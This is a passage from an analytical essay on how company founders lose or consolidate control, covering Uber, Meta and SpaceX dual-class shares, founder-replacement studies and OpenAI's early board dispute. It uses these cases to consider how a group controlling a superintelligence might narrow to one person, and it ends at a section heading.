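### Travis Kalanick at Uber

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the taxi-hailing company Uber, seemed harder to remove because he had run the company since 2010 and held shares with extra votes. The most detailed account of his position is the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that the venture capital firm Benchmark filed when it sued him. It presents one side's case, and its claims about his motives warrant more caution than its figures.

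Kalanick had fewer votes at Uber than Benchmark did. He owned about 10 per cent of the stock and had 16 per cent of the votes, while Benchmark owned 13 per cent of the stock and had 20 per cent of the votes. Both had roughly one and a half times as many votes as their stock alone would have given them.

Kalanick's main strength was on Uber's board, which had eight voting seats in early 2016. The investment firms Benchmark and TPG each chose one director, as did Expa-1, which chose Uber's other founder, Garrett Camp. Kalanick had a seat as chief executive, and the holders of most of the Class B shares chose the other four directors. Benchmark claims that Kalanick and his allies controlled that class. If so, they could fill five of the eight seats, including his own.

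In June 2016 Uber's shareholders approved three more board seats and agreed that Kalanick could name all three directors. He and his allies could now fill eight of the eleven seats. More importantly, the new seats did not depend on his job, so he could appoint himself to one if he stopped being chief executive. Under the old arrangement he would have lost his seat and needed other Class B holders to give him another. Benchmark admits that it voted for the change, which it believes would have failed without its votes.

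The next year brought a series of scandals, including complaints of sexual harassment and a lawsuit over stolen trade secrets. On 13 June 2017 Uber published the results of a law firm's inquiry, whose first recommendation was to reconsider Kalanick's responsibilities. A week later five investors wrote to demand his resignation. McGirt (2017), in *Travis Kalanick 2.0 Launches Today*, names them as Benchmark, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and Fidelity. According to KQED, their letter reached him in Chicago and hours of pressure followed. He resigned that evening.

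The five investors had about 40 per cent of the votes, short of a majority. None of these accounts describes a board vote to dismiss Kalanick. But the investors could threaten to campaign publicly for his removal, and Benchmark could sue. Benchmark claims in its complaint that it held back from both because of what Kalanick promised in his resignation letter. He had agreed to fill two of his three new board seats with independent people, and to let nearly all the other directors approve them.

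Two days later Kalanick gave up the chief executive's board seat, as the rules required, and appointed himself to one of the three new ones. He then declined to sign the contract that would have bound him to his promise about the other two. On 10 August Benchmark asked a Delaware court to abolish all three new seats, arguing that Kalanick had concealed misconduct when he asked shareholders to approve them.

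Kalanick called the lawsuit a fabrication. His lawyers argued that the dispute belonged in arbitration and pointed out that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million into more than $7 billion (Fortune, 2017). Benchmark then asked the judge to stop him from filling the two empty board seats in the meantime, complaining that he was interfering in the search for a new chief executive (Fortune, *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick*, 2017).

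Other investors disagreed with Benchmark. According to Fortune (2017), Shervin Pishevar and others failed to persuade the firm to leave the board and sell much of its stake, and Pishevar and Steve Russell then announced that they would intervene in the case. In the example of the five-seat board, the two investors vote together, but real investors may split, as founders do.

### Who gained from each ouster

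| Founder removed | Who acted against him | Who gained the most | What he kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, Twitter | Dorsey, by Bilton's disputed account | Dorsey | Not recorded in these accounts |
| Jobs, Apple, 1985 | Sculley and the board | Sculley, a hired manager | Shares, and the chairmanship until he resigned |
| Dorsey, Twitter, 2008 | Williams and investor directors | Williams | A board seat without a vote |
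| Williams, Twitter, 2010 | The board, encouraged by Dorsey in Bilton's account | Costolo, a hired manager, and later Dorsey | The largest shareholding and a board seat |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Five investors | The investors | Shares and a board seat |

Only the first and third of these ousters clearly left another founder stronger, and neither gave him lasting control. Removing a rival consolidates control only if the winner no longer needs the allies who helped him. Williams replaced Dorsey with the board's help and still needed its support afterwards, so he was exposed to the same kind of removal two years later. Zuckerberg was much stronger when he fired Saverin, because he already had Saverin's votes and had been Facebook's sole director.

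Jobs and Dorsey both built another company after losing power, and both later regained it. Apple bought Jobs's company, which gave him a direct way back. Dorsey's route is less clear, although his seat on Twitter's board kept him close to the people who could reappoint him. Their colleagues could not stop them from working elsewhere, but a group that controlled a superintelligence might be able to stop a former member from building anything that could give him a way back.

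## Dual-class shares at Meta and SpaceX

Jobs, Williams and Kalanick lost power at companies where they held a minority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, formerly Facebook, and Elon Musk at the rocket company SpaceX each hold a majority. Both companies also develop advanced AI. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, the lead independent director includes "personal superintelligence" in the company's vision. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

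Zuckerberg owns about 13.5 per cent of Meta, and Musk about 46 per cent of SpaceX. Each has a majority of the votes because his company has dual-class shares, meaning that one class carries more votes per share than another. At both companies a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. The public buys Class A, while founders and other insiders hold Class B. The two classes have the same claim on profits. Some companies give insiders 20 votes per share, according to Fortune (2026).

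Ten-vote shares let a founder control a company while owning a small part of it. If he holds all the ten-vote shares, which make up a fraction x of the company, and other shareholders hold the rest with one vote per share, he has 10x votes to their 1 − x. He therefore has a majority when x is more than 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

### How other people's sales can give one founder control

A ten-vote share usually becomes a one-vote share when its holder sells it. This rule stops outsiders from buying extra votes, but it concentrates control among the insiders who don't sell.

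Suppose Ines, Jon and Kofi each hold 100 million ten-vote shares, and the public holds 700 million one-vote shares. Each founder has 10 per cent of the equity and 1 billion of the 3.7 billion votes, or 27 per cent. Ines then sells all her shares to the public, and later Jon does the same.

| After this event | Kofi's equity | Kofi's votes | The public's votes | Fewest holders who make a majority |
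|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flotation | 10% | 27.0% | 18.9% | 2 |
| Ines sells out | 10% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 2 |
| Jon sells out | 10% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 1 |

Kofi now controls the company without having bought a share. He has 1 billion votes throughout, but each sale eliminates 900 million of the votes that could oppose him. If the shares had kept their ten votes each after being sold, he would still have 27 per cent of the votes.

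In the earlier example of Tern Software, Ana had to buy Chloe's shares to gain a majority, whereas Kofi only has to wait. He also gains if the board dismisses Jon and Jon then sells his shares, so an ouster that doesn't immediately change anyone's voting power can still consolidate control later. The same would happen in any group where a departing member's vote lapses. If three people jointly instruct an AI system and two of them leave, the third decides alone unless the rules require replacements.

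Kofi's majority is fragile, though, because he owns barely more than one-eleventh of the company. He would lose it if he sold 10 million shares, which would leave him with 49.7 per cent of the votes. He would also lose it if the company issued 100 million new one-vote shares to buy another business, since he would then have exactly half. A company can avoid this by paying with non-voting shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of these shares that it can issue without reducing its founders' voting power.

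### Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Facebook filed to go public in 2012 with ten-vote Class B shares that holders could convert into Class A shares at any time. According to an insider's filing from that year, reproduced by FinancialReports, certain transfers also converted them.

Zuckerberg needed other shareholders' votes to control the company. He had 28.4 per cent of the Class B shares, but agreements with other holders gave him the votes of at least 57.1 per cent, according to the Benton Institute's *Zuckerberg Takes Control, You Get $100*. Dustin Moskovitz, Sean Parker and several investment firms had given him an irrevocable proxy, so he could cast their votes and they could not withdraw that permission. By 2012 he was casting the votes of Moskovitz and Parker, who had both received shares in the issue that diluted Saverin. TechCentral puts his total voting power at 56.9 per cent, about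 half of it from his own shares.

Zuckerberg alone therefore already controlled a majority of the votes at Facebook before it went public. The company also told investors that if he still controlled it when he died, he could pass control to a successor he chose.

According to the Benton Institute, DealBook columnist Steven Davidoff predicted that Zuckerberg's power would grow as other Class B holders sold their shares. The number of Class B shares later fell by about half.

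| Date | Class A shares | Class B shares | Class B's part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 1,684 million | 698 million | 81% |
| January 2014 | 1,976 million | 574 million | 74% |
| January 2016 | 2,295 million | 551 million | 71% |
| April 2026 | 2,196 million | 342 million | 61% |

The share counts for the first two dates come from annual reports that Docoh reproduces, those for the third date come from Facebook, and those for the last come from Meta.

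Class B lost much of its voting power over these years, but Zuckerberg did not, because he came to own almost the whole class. In 2015 he controlled 55 per cent of the votes (Fortune, 2015). By April 2026 he held 99.8 per cent of Class B and 60.8 per cent of all votes. Everyone else, including any co-founder who still had Class B shares, held about 554,000 of the 342 million Class B shares. His control used to rest on proxy agreements with allies, which can hardly matter any more now that his own shares give him a majority. Over the same period, his equity fell from about 28 per cent to 13.5 per cent.

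The conversion rule increased Zuckerberg's share of the votes. Between January 2013 and April 2026, the number of Class B shares fell by about 356 million. If other people still held those shares, with ten votes each, he would have roughly 39 per cent of the votes and would need allies again. Some of the shares were probably his own, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of his colleagues' sales.

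In December 2013, Zuckerberg also sold shares himself, offering 41.35 million at $55.05 each, or about $2.3 billion in total (Facebook, 2013). He did so mainly to pay the tax on exercising an option to buy 60 million Class B shares. After both transactions, he held almost 19 million more shares than before.

Zuckerberg's decision to give away most of his fortune posed a larger problem for his control. In a *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016), he said that he and his wife would give 99 per cent of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives, and that a new class of stock would let him do this while keeping founder control. The board proposed giving every shareholder new non-voting Class C shares. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) defended this as the best arrangement for the company and its shareholders.

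The plan would have worked like a three-for-one stock split, with two non-voting shares issued for each existing share. Zuckerberg could then have sold or given away two-thirds of his equity without losing any votes. He could also have sold Class B shares until he held one-eleventh of the voting shares and still controlled Facebook. Since voting shares would have been only a third of the total, that stake would have been 1/33 of the company, or about 3 per cent.

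Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016 (Griffith, 2016), but Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to guarantee approval. Some of the other shareholders sued, objecting in a complaint published by the law firm Chimicles (2016) that Facebook could also use non-voting shares to buy companies and pay employees without weakening Zuckerberg's "iron-clad grip". Fortune (2016) was unsympathetic, replying that the plaintiffs had always been at a disadvantage.

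Meta's 2026 proxy statement lists only Class A and Class B shares, but a different arrangement now serves part of the same purpose. The holding company of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the couple's philanthropic organisation, has 109 million Class B shares. Zuckerberg votes them as sole trustee of the trust that owns the holding company.

### How Meta's other shareholders have voted

Shareholders have repeatedly proposed to give each Meta share one vote. The proposal failed in 2015 and again on 27 May 2026. The 2026 version, from NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, asked the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or another period the board could justify. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records about 1.31 billion votes for it and 3.65 billion against, so it won 26.5 per cent.

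Zuckerberg has 3.42 billion votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, other shareholders cast only about 230 million of the opposing votes. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* excludes his votes on that assumption and finds that 85.2 per cent of the rest supported the proposal. Supporters of similar proposals claimed 84 per cent in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and 88 per cent in 2025.

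These figures leave out shareholders who didn't vote, but most outside votes would have favoured ending the structure even if all the outsiders who didn't vote had opposed it. Outside shareholders had about 2.2 billion votes available in 2026 and cast 1.31 billion of them, or 60 per cent, for the proposal.

The same estimate suggests that outsiders don't want to remove Zuckerberg, since about 79 per cent of their votes supported him as a director. John Elkann, another director, won only 44.6 per cent of the outside vote but kept his seat with Zuckerberg's support. A controller's votes therefore decide who supervises him, even when most other shareholders disagree.

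Outsiders must estimate these numbers because Meta does not report votes by class. ICCR (2026), an American network of investors, argued for requiring it to do so because the holders of the two classes appear to want different things. The board opposed the proposal, saying that Meta's existing disclosures were enough. The proposal also failed, although about 65 per cent of the outside vote supported it.

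### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with rules that protect its founder more thoroughly than Meta's do. Musk had 85.1 per cent of the votes before the flotation, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company's prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows that the basic offering of 556 million new Class A shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all, would reduce his voting power by only 0.7 of a percentage point.

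Both percentages include shares that he could still acquire by exercising stock options. Without those shares, the prospectus gives him 82.3 per cent of the votes if the banks running the sale used their right to buy extra shares. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did.

Musk's 46 per cent of the equity includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that will vest only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. Unvested shares can give colleagues a reason to dismiss a founder, but these help protect Musk because he can already vote them. He would still have about 78 per cent of the votes without them.

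The Class B shareholders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which means five of the eight. All shareholders together elect the other three. Musk owns 91.6 per cent of Class B, so he chooses the first five, and his overall voting majority lets him choose the other three.

The special right to elect five directors would matter if Musk sold most of his shares. The other Class B holders have about 477 million shares, so he would control the class as long as he kept slightly more than that. He could sell over nine-tenths of his holding and still choose a majority of the board, with about 3.6 per cent of the company and 22 per cent of the votes. If the other Class B holders sold their shares, he could do so with an even smaller stake. Zuckerberg has no such safeguard at Meta, and would lose his majority of the votes if his stake fell below one-eleventh of the company.

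Musk is also much harder to dismiss than Jobs or Dorsey was. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its charter lets only holders of a majority of the Class B shares remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He owns that majority, so nobody, including the board, can remove him without his consent, even temporarily.

Another group also can't easily build up a rival block of Class B shares, because the shares become Class A on most transfers and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. Shares transferred to family members and some trusts keep their ten votes each, so the structure could outlast Musk.

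Ordinary shareholders have few ways to challenge any of this. To sue on SpaceX's behalf, a shareholder must hold 3 per cent of its shares, alone or with others, which was about $53 billion of stock at the flotation price. The bylaws also require disputes to go to a specialist Texas court or to arbitration, without a jury. eBay could rely on fiduciary duty after it lost its contractual rights at craigslist, but SpaceX shareholders would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similarly serious.

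Even a protest vote like Meta's would be difficult to arrange at SpaceX. To put most kinds of proposal before a meeting, a shareholder must solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18 per cent of the votes in total, so the proposer would have to ask Musk for his support.

These rules now also cover xAI. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions between companies under common control. If that is right, the merger did not reduce the number of people whose agreement was needed at xAI, because Musk already controlled it. But it put xAI under a parent company whose board he chooses, a power he cannot lose while he keeps most of the Class B shares. Anyone who wanted to take formal control of xAI's systems away from him would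 now have to overcome the protections in SpaceX's charter.

### Should founders keep control for ever?

Companies usually defend dual-class shares as a way to let founders plan for the long term. The legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani build on this defense, arguing that a founder may see value in a project that investors cannot yet judge. If investors can remove him before the project succeeds, he may have to abandon good ideas that he can't prove in time. Extra votes protect him until the results are known, and investors who dislike the arrangement can refuse to buy the shares.

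Critics reply that the same protection covers a founder with bad ideas. *The Facebook IPO's Face-Off with Dual Class Stock Structure* records that some early commentators welcomed Zuckerberg's arrangements as enlightened, while others feared he might become "some Mad King". Before SpaceX went public, a group of investment officials objected in a letter that shareholders would bear most of the economic risk while Musk could silence them, according to Fortune (2026).

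It can be hard to tell whether a project is visionary or mistaken while it is under way. In its 2026 proposal, NorthStar blamed alarm over Meta's AI spending for a $214 billion fall in the company's market value in October 2025, and called this a failure of governance. By Goshen and Hamdani's argument, Zuckerberg may instead have been making the kind of investment that needs protection from nervous shareholders. The fall in the share price can't show which view is right, since both sides would expect investors to dislike a project they didn't understand.

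The legal scholars Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the case for founder control weakens with time and as the founder's stake shrinks. The best leader for a company when it goes public may not be the best 20 years later, when the technology and the market have changed. By then investors have also had a long time to judge the founder's vision.

As a founder's stake shrinks, he bears less of the loss from a project that benefits him at the company's expense. Suppose a project would cost Meta $1 billion but give Zuckerberg personal satisfaction or influence that he values at $200 million. With 28 per cent of the company, he would bear $280 million of the loss and have reason to refuse. With 13.5 per cent, he would bear only $135 million, so the project would be worth it to him, though every other shareholder would lose. Musk, with 46 per cent of SpaceX, would bear $460 million of a similar loss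 there. The objection is therefore weaker against Musk today than against Zuckerberg, but SpaceX's charter would let Musk keep control of the board with a stake so small that he would bear only $36 million.

Meta's board replies that all its directors except Zuckerberg are independent, and that various studies show dual-class structures do not harm performance. The directors' independence is a limited safeguard, because Zuckerberg can replace any of them. The board doesn't name the studies, and simple comparisons between dual-class and single-class companies would be misleading, because founders with especially promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. Their companies might do well despite the structure. A fairer test would follow dual-class companies for years after they go public and compare them with single-class companies of the same age, to see whether any early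 advantage fades.

One compromise is a sunset, a rule that ends special voting rights on a set date or after an event such as the founder's death, his retirement or a fall in his stake below some minimum. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose recommendation NorthStar cites, favours phasing out dual-class shares over seven years. If Facebook had adopted a seven-year limit when it went public in May 2012, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have ended in May 2019, and his current shares would give him 13.5 per cent of the votes. The conversion rules in SpaceX's prospectus contain no sunset.

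A fixed date might remove a founder's protection just before a long project succeeds. Letting the other shareholders vote to extend the arrangement when it expires would solve this, since a founder who had convinced them of his vision would keep his extra votes. On the evidence of the 2026 meeting, Zuckerberg would probably lose his, though most of the same shareholders would still want him on the board. A fixed date could also come too late. If a company built a superintelligence in the fifth year, its controller would have two more years to find other ways to make himself impossible to remove.

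## How often founders are removed, and who gains control

Most founders who raise money from investors soon own too little of their company to control it, though Zuckerberg and Musk are exceptions. Carta's *Who Owns What in Startups From 10M to 5 Billion Valuation* uses data from 10,809 American software companies that had raised venture capital in the previous five years. By the time such a company is worth $25 million to $49 million, its founders together typically own less than half of it. At about $200 million, investors as a group own the majority.

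Founders also often lose the job of chief executive. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) used surveys of 6,130 private American start-ups in technology and life sciences, collected between 2005 and 2012. The median company was about six years old and had 26 employees. A founder was still chief executive at 49 per cent of the companies, and founders owned more than half the shares at 41 per cent. But founders and other insiders held a majority of board seats at only 21 per cent.

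These three kinds of control were largely unrelated. Founders who owned most of the shares were no more likely than other founders to run the company or control its board. Being chief executive was weakly correlated with controlling the board, and the correlation Wasserman reports implies that founders did both at roughly one company in eight.

### Why success puts founders at risk

Wasserman (2003), in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, found that a company's success can make its founding chief executive more likely to be replaced. He studied 202 internet companies using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes after some earlier event. The chance of replacement rose dramatically when a company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside funding. STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a recorded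 talk, describes founders celebrating these milestones without realising that they are now more likely to lose their jobs.

Wasserman argues that a technical founder is often the best person to build the product but not to sell it or manage several departments. New funding also brings in investors who want board seats, so the founder becomes easier to replace just as his skills become less useful. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of its five board seats in exchange for two large rounds of funding. When Wily needed a third round, the board replaced him with an experienced manager, who later sold the company for $375 million. Cirne started his next company alone, funded it himself for as long as he could, and kept control of the board.

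Venture capitalists seem to speed up the replacement of founders. Using hand-collected data on Silicon Valley start-ups, Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start‐Up Firms*, found that companies with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. This was true both when the change looked hostile and when it looked mutually agreed. According to *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, these decisions often reflect what investors think is best for the business rather than what the entrepreneur wants. Replacement rates at venture-backed companies may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to a founding team that doesn't need outside money.

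### From business plan to stock market

In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their IPO, and then for about three more years. The median company was 23 months old at the time of the business plan and went public 34 months later. Most of the IPOs took place between 1998 and 2000.

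| | Business plan | Flotation | About three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies observed | 50 | 50 | 32 |
| A founder is chief executive | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| A founder is a director or one of the top five managers | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| Chief executive is the same person as at the business plan | | 72% | 44% |
| Company owns patents or specialised physical assets | 56% | 78% | 84% |

Kaplan and colleagues count 14 chief executives as new at flotation, but half of them had filled vacancies at companies that had no chief executive when they wrote their business plans. Of the 43 companies that already had a chief executive at that stage, only seven, or 16 per cent, had replaced him by flotation.

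The figures for the last period are less certain because 18 of the 50 companies are missing. Eight had been taken over, three had gone bankrupt, and seven had not been public for long enough. A founder was chief executive at 12 of the remaining 32. The share for all 50 would be 24 per cent if none of the missing companies had a founder in charge, and 60 per cent if all of them did.

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the 50 start-ups replaced their chief executives at a rate of roughly 10 per cent a year over the whole period. The rate at large American companies was 16 per cent between 1998 and 2005. The comparison favours the start-ups, because companies that do badly replace their leaders more often and all 50 did well enough to go public. Still, it gives no reason to think that founders of successful companies are unusually likely to lose the top job, which may simply be one that people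 seldom keep for long.

Companies that already owned more patents or specialised equipment at the business plan stage later replaced more of their managers. A company may find it easier to do without its early leaders once it owns what they know. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering* reports a matching result from several industries: founding chief executives were more likely to still be in the job at flotation when the top managers had more specialised technical knowledge. The study also supports Wasserman's paradox, because founders were less likely to be in charge at companies that had completed more funding rounds.

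These findings bear on Forethought's argument that a leader with AI workers would stop needing his allies. Founders seem least likely to be removed while the company depends on what they know. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection from everyone in the group except whoever controlled the systems.

### Does removing a founder help the company?

Wasserman tested whether companies do better without their founders in control. If they do, investors have a reason to remove founders, and that reason might not apply to other groups. He scored each company in his survey from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was chief executive and another if insiders had a majority on the board. He reports that each extra point reduced the company's valuation by 17.1 to 22.0 per cent.

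Those percentages are slightly too high. The lower one, Wasserman's 17.1 per cent, comes from a model in which an extra point reduces the natural logarithm of the valuation by 0.158. This multiplies the valuation by e^(−0.158), or about 0.854, a fall of 14.6 per cent. The 17.1 per cent is how much more a company is worth with one point less. The same correction turns 22.0 per cent into 18.0.

The model behind the lower figure compares each company with itself in different years, using the 49 per cent that answered the survey more than once. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between companies, such as a better original idea, but not the possibility that a company's prospects improved between surveys and attracted investors who then demanded board seats. In that case the founders would have lost control because the company was succeeding, rather than the other way round.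 Wasserman acknowledges that the effect could run in either direction.

Comparing companies that replaced their founders with companies that didn't is harder still. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017) points out that founders may leave by choice because they think the company is doomed, or because they only enjoy the early stages. If founders leave because they expect failure, replacement would look harmful even if the new chief executive did an excellent job. A convincing test needs a factor that makes founders easier to replace at some companies but is unrelated to those companies' prospects, such as a legal change that frees experienced managers to switch employers.

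The same difficulty affects Yan Zhang and Salim Chahine's study of 1,156 venture-backed IPOs. They found that changing CEO before an IPO can raise both valuation and performance, according to Rice University's *Changing CEO before IPO may raise valuation* (2020). But boards choose when to change CEO, and may be more willing to do so when they can attract a very good successor.

Investors disagree about whether founders should run their companies. When Marc Andreessen announced his venture capital firm in 2009, he said it strongly favoured founders who intended to be chief executive (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). His partner Ben Horowitz called this the most controversial part of their strategy. By 2021 the preference looked much less controversial. Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021) described the typical American start-up as a monarchy and reported no sign that investors paid less for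 founder-controlled companies, citing Tesla as one that traded at a premium.

Ewens and Malenko's 2025 study of start-up boards, discussed above, is consistent with this. Investors took control of the board much less often at companies that first raised money in 2013 than at those that did so in 2003. Most of the replacement rates in this section come from earlier companies, so they may be too high for founders today. But if founders now keep control more often, they also have more control to fight over among themselves.

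### A new chief executive is not a sole ruler

These studies mostly measure whether a founder still runs the company, and don't measure whether one founder has gained power over the others. The difference is clear when we check whether each of the earlier cases left the company without a founder as chief executive.

| Founder who lost out | Did the company go from a founding chief executive to an outsider? | Why |
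|---|---|---|
| Saverin, Facebook | No | Zuckerberg stayed in charge |
| Glass, Twitter | No | He was not chief executive |
| Jobs, Apple, 1985 | No | Sculley already had the job |
| Dorsey, Twitter, 2008 | No | Another founder replaced him |
| Williams, Twitter, 2010 | Yes | Costolo replaced him |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Yes | Uber hired his successor from outside |

The measure misses the first four cases, including the three in which another founder gained control. It counts only the two in which the job went to someone who wasn't a founder. That is also the usual outcome elsewhere, since Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that founders' successors typically come from outside the organisation.

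The rate at which founders are replaced therefore doesn't measure how much control is consolidated. In the hypothetical Tern Software example, Ben's dismissal left the votes as divided as before, and Ana gained her majority through a sale in which nobody lost their job.

Many companies in these samples had only one founder, so they had no co-founder to remove. This was true of 21 of the 49 companies whose founders Kaplan and colleagues could identify. In Wasserman's sample, the average company had 2.7 founders, and larger teams tended to keep less control. But he measured the combined control of founders and insiders, so his results don't show which of them lost it.

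There appears to be no published study of how often a group of founders shrinks until one of them controls the company. Such a study would have to follow founding teams from the start, record each founder's voting power as well as job, and include companies that failed.

Judging by the existing figures, it was probably rare for one founder to take control from the others in venture-backed companies in the 1990s. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that, just before flotation, founders held between 10.8 and 19.6 per cent of the value their companies had created. Even if one person held that whole stake, it wouldn't normally be enough to control a company unless the shares carried extra votes. Most of these founding groups probably lost control to outsiders before any one member could take it from the others.

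### Why the famous cases mislead

The cases at Facebook, Apple, Twitter and Uber are well documented because they were dramatic. Suppose that 10 out of 100 founding teams break up in a bitter ouster. If journalists write at length about half of those teams and one in twenty of the other 90, they will produce 5 stories about ousters for every 4.5 about the rest. A reader would conclude that more than half of founding teams end in an ouster, when the true rate is one in ten.

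Ousters also mostly go unnoticed when the company fails. Saverin's dispute attracted a book and a film because Facebook had become enormously successful. If it had failed in 2006, his shares would have been worthless, he would have had little reason to sue, and probably nobody would have leaked the emails. Leaving out the failed companies makes it look as though ruthless founders build successful companies, even if ruthlessness makes no difference or does harm.

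Counting ousters accurately would still be difficult, because people disguise them. Twitter's official account in 2008 was that Dorsey had made way for Williams, so a researcher relying on company announcements would have recorded a voluntary exit. A founder who has lost a fight may agree to such a story to protect his reputation or severance pay, while the company wants to reassure customers. Later writers also make the opposite mistake when they say that Apple fired Jobs in September 1985, although he resigned.

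Replacement rates overstate how often founders are forced out, because they include founders who left because they were tired or wanted to start something new. Counts of openly hostile removals omit forced departures that everyone agreed to describe as friendly, so they probably understate it.

### Partnerships that lasted

Some founders share power for decades. Bill Hewlett and David Packard started the electronics company Hewlett-Packard in 1939. When Packard left in 1969 to become deputy secretary of defence, Hewlett ran the company without him and had a good opportunity to shut him out, but Packard returned as chairman after leaving the government. Hewlett left the board in 1987, and Packard retired as chairman in 1993.

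Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 and gave up their executive jobs at its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019. At that point they had about 51 per cent of the votes between them, roughly a quarter each, so neither could control the company alone. Google also shows that replacement rates can mislead. In 2001 the founders handed the chief executive's job to Eric Schmidt, an experienced outsider, who still held it when Google went public in 2004. A study of founding chief executives would count Google among the companies that had replaced theirs, although its two founders remained in control.

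Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar founded the Australian software company Atlassian in 2002 and ran it as joint chief executives until 2024. Farquhar then stepped down, apparently without a dispute, leaving Cannon-Brookes as sole chief executive.

These three partnerships show that success and a great deal of money don't inevitably lead founders to turn on each other. But they were chosen because they lasted, so they aren't evidence of how common such partnerships are. All three were also pairs, and two partners with similar stakes can't form a majority against each other. In a group of five or six, some members can always combine against the rest.

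### Can any of these rates be applied to a group controlling a superintelligence?

Kaplan and colleagues found annual turnover of 10 per cent. If each of five people had a 10 per cent chance of leaving every year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would still be there after five years would be 0.9^25, or about 7 per cent.

That calculation is wrong in several ways. The 10 per cent applies to chief executives, who hold the job that investors most want to change, and it includes people who left willingly. A founder can quit and keep his shares, but a member who left this group might lose all influence over the superintelligence, so few would leave willingly. Companies also usually fill a vacancy, while the remaining rulers might prefer to leave it empty. Departures wouldn't be independent either, because removing one member requires an alliance among others, and one successful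 removal could make the next easier or harder.

The rate at which start-ups remove founders doesn't set a reliable maximum or minimum for a group that controls a superintelligence. Investors and the need for new skills drive much of the turnover at start-ups. Removals would be rarer if neither mattered to the group, which might be the case if its AI system could earn money and do the work. But a founder who wants to push out a colleague today has to consider lawsuits, and may need that colleague's expertise or the goodwill of staff who like him. If a superintelligence freed the group from those constraints, removals could become much more common.

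These statistics can't be used to estimate how quickly a group building superintelligence would shrink, or how likely it would be to shrink to one person. Their most useful evidence is that founders became easier to replace after the product worked and after their knowledge had been built into things the company owned. A member of the group would therefore be wise to secure his position before the system was finished.

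## OpenAI's founders and the dispute over who would control AGI

OpenAI's founders began arguing over their roles in 2017, when the organisation had 55 staff and its best-known system played a video game. They expected to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the founders feared that even AGI could make one person a dictator.

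OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Greg Brockman ran the engineering and Ilya Sutskever led the research. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody owned any part of it or could win control by buying shares. Ownership became a question only when the founders decided they needed more money than donors would give.

### What Musk asked for

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion, still far more than a charity could hope to raise. The four men agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. While Musk was suing it, OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails and messages from the next two months. It chose what to include, but it reproduced the most important emails at length.

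Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job. Shivon Zilis, his adviser and go-between with OpenAI, reported that he seemed fairly inflexible about owning 50 to 60 per cent. On the night of 12 September he set out his plan for the board. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, at first Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk, would appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members.

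Under the plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment.

| Directors on the board | Share of votes held by Musk's four | Can the four decide alone? | Can the four block a new director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 50% | No | Yes |
| 12 | 33% | No | Yes |
| 16 | 25% | No | Yes |

Musk's majority would have ended as soon as an eighth director joined, but his four appointees could have blocked that indefinitely. Musk called a quarter of the votes his minimum comfort level, and said he and his co-founders should probably lose if all the other directors opposed them. He may well have meant to let the board grow, but his plan would not have required him to.

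The plan protected the other founders' seats, because removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the directors. Musk's four directors could not have expelled the other three, though they could have outvoted them on everything else.

### The reply from Brockman and Sutskever

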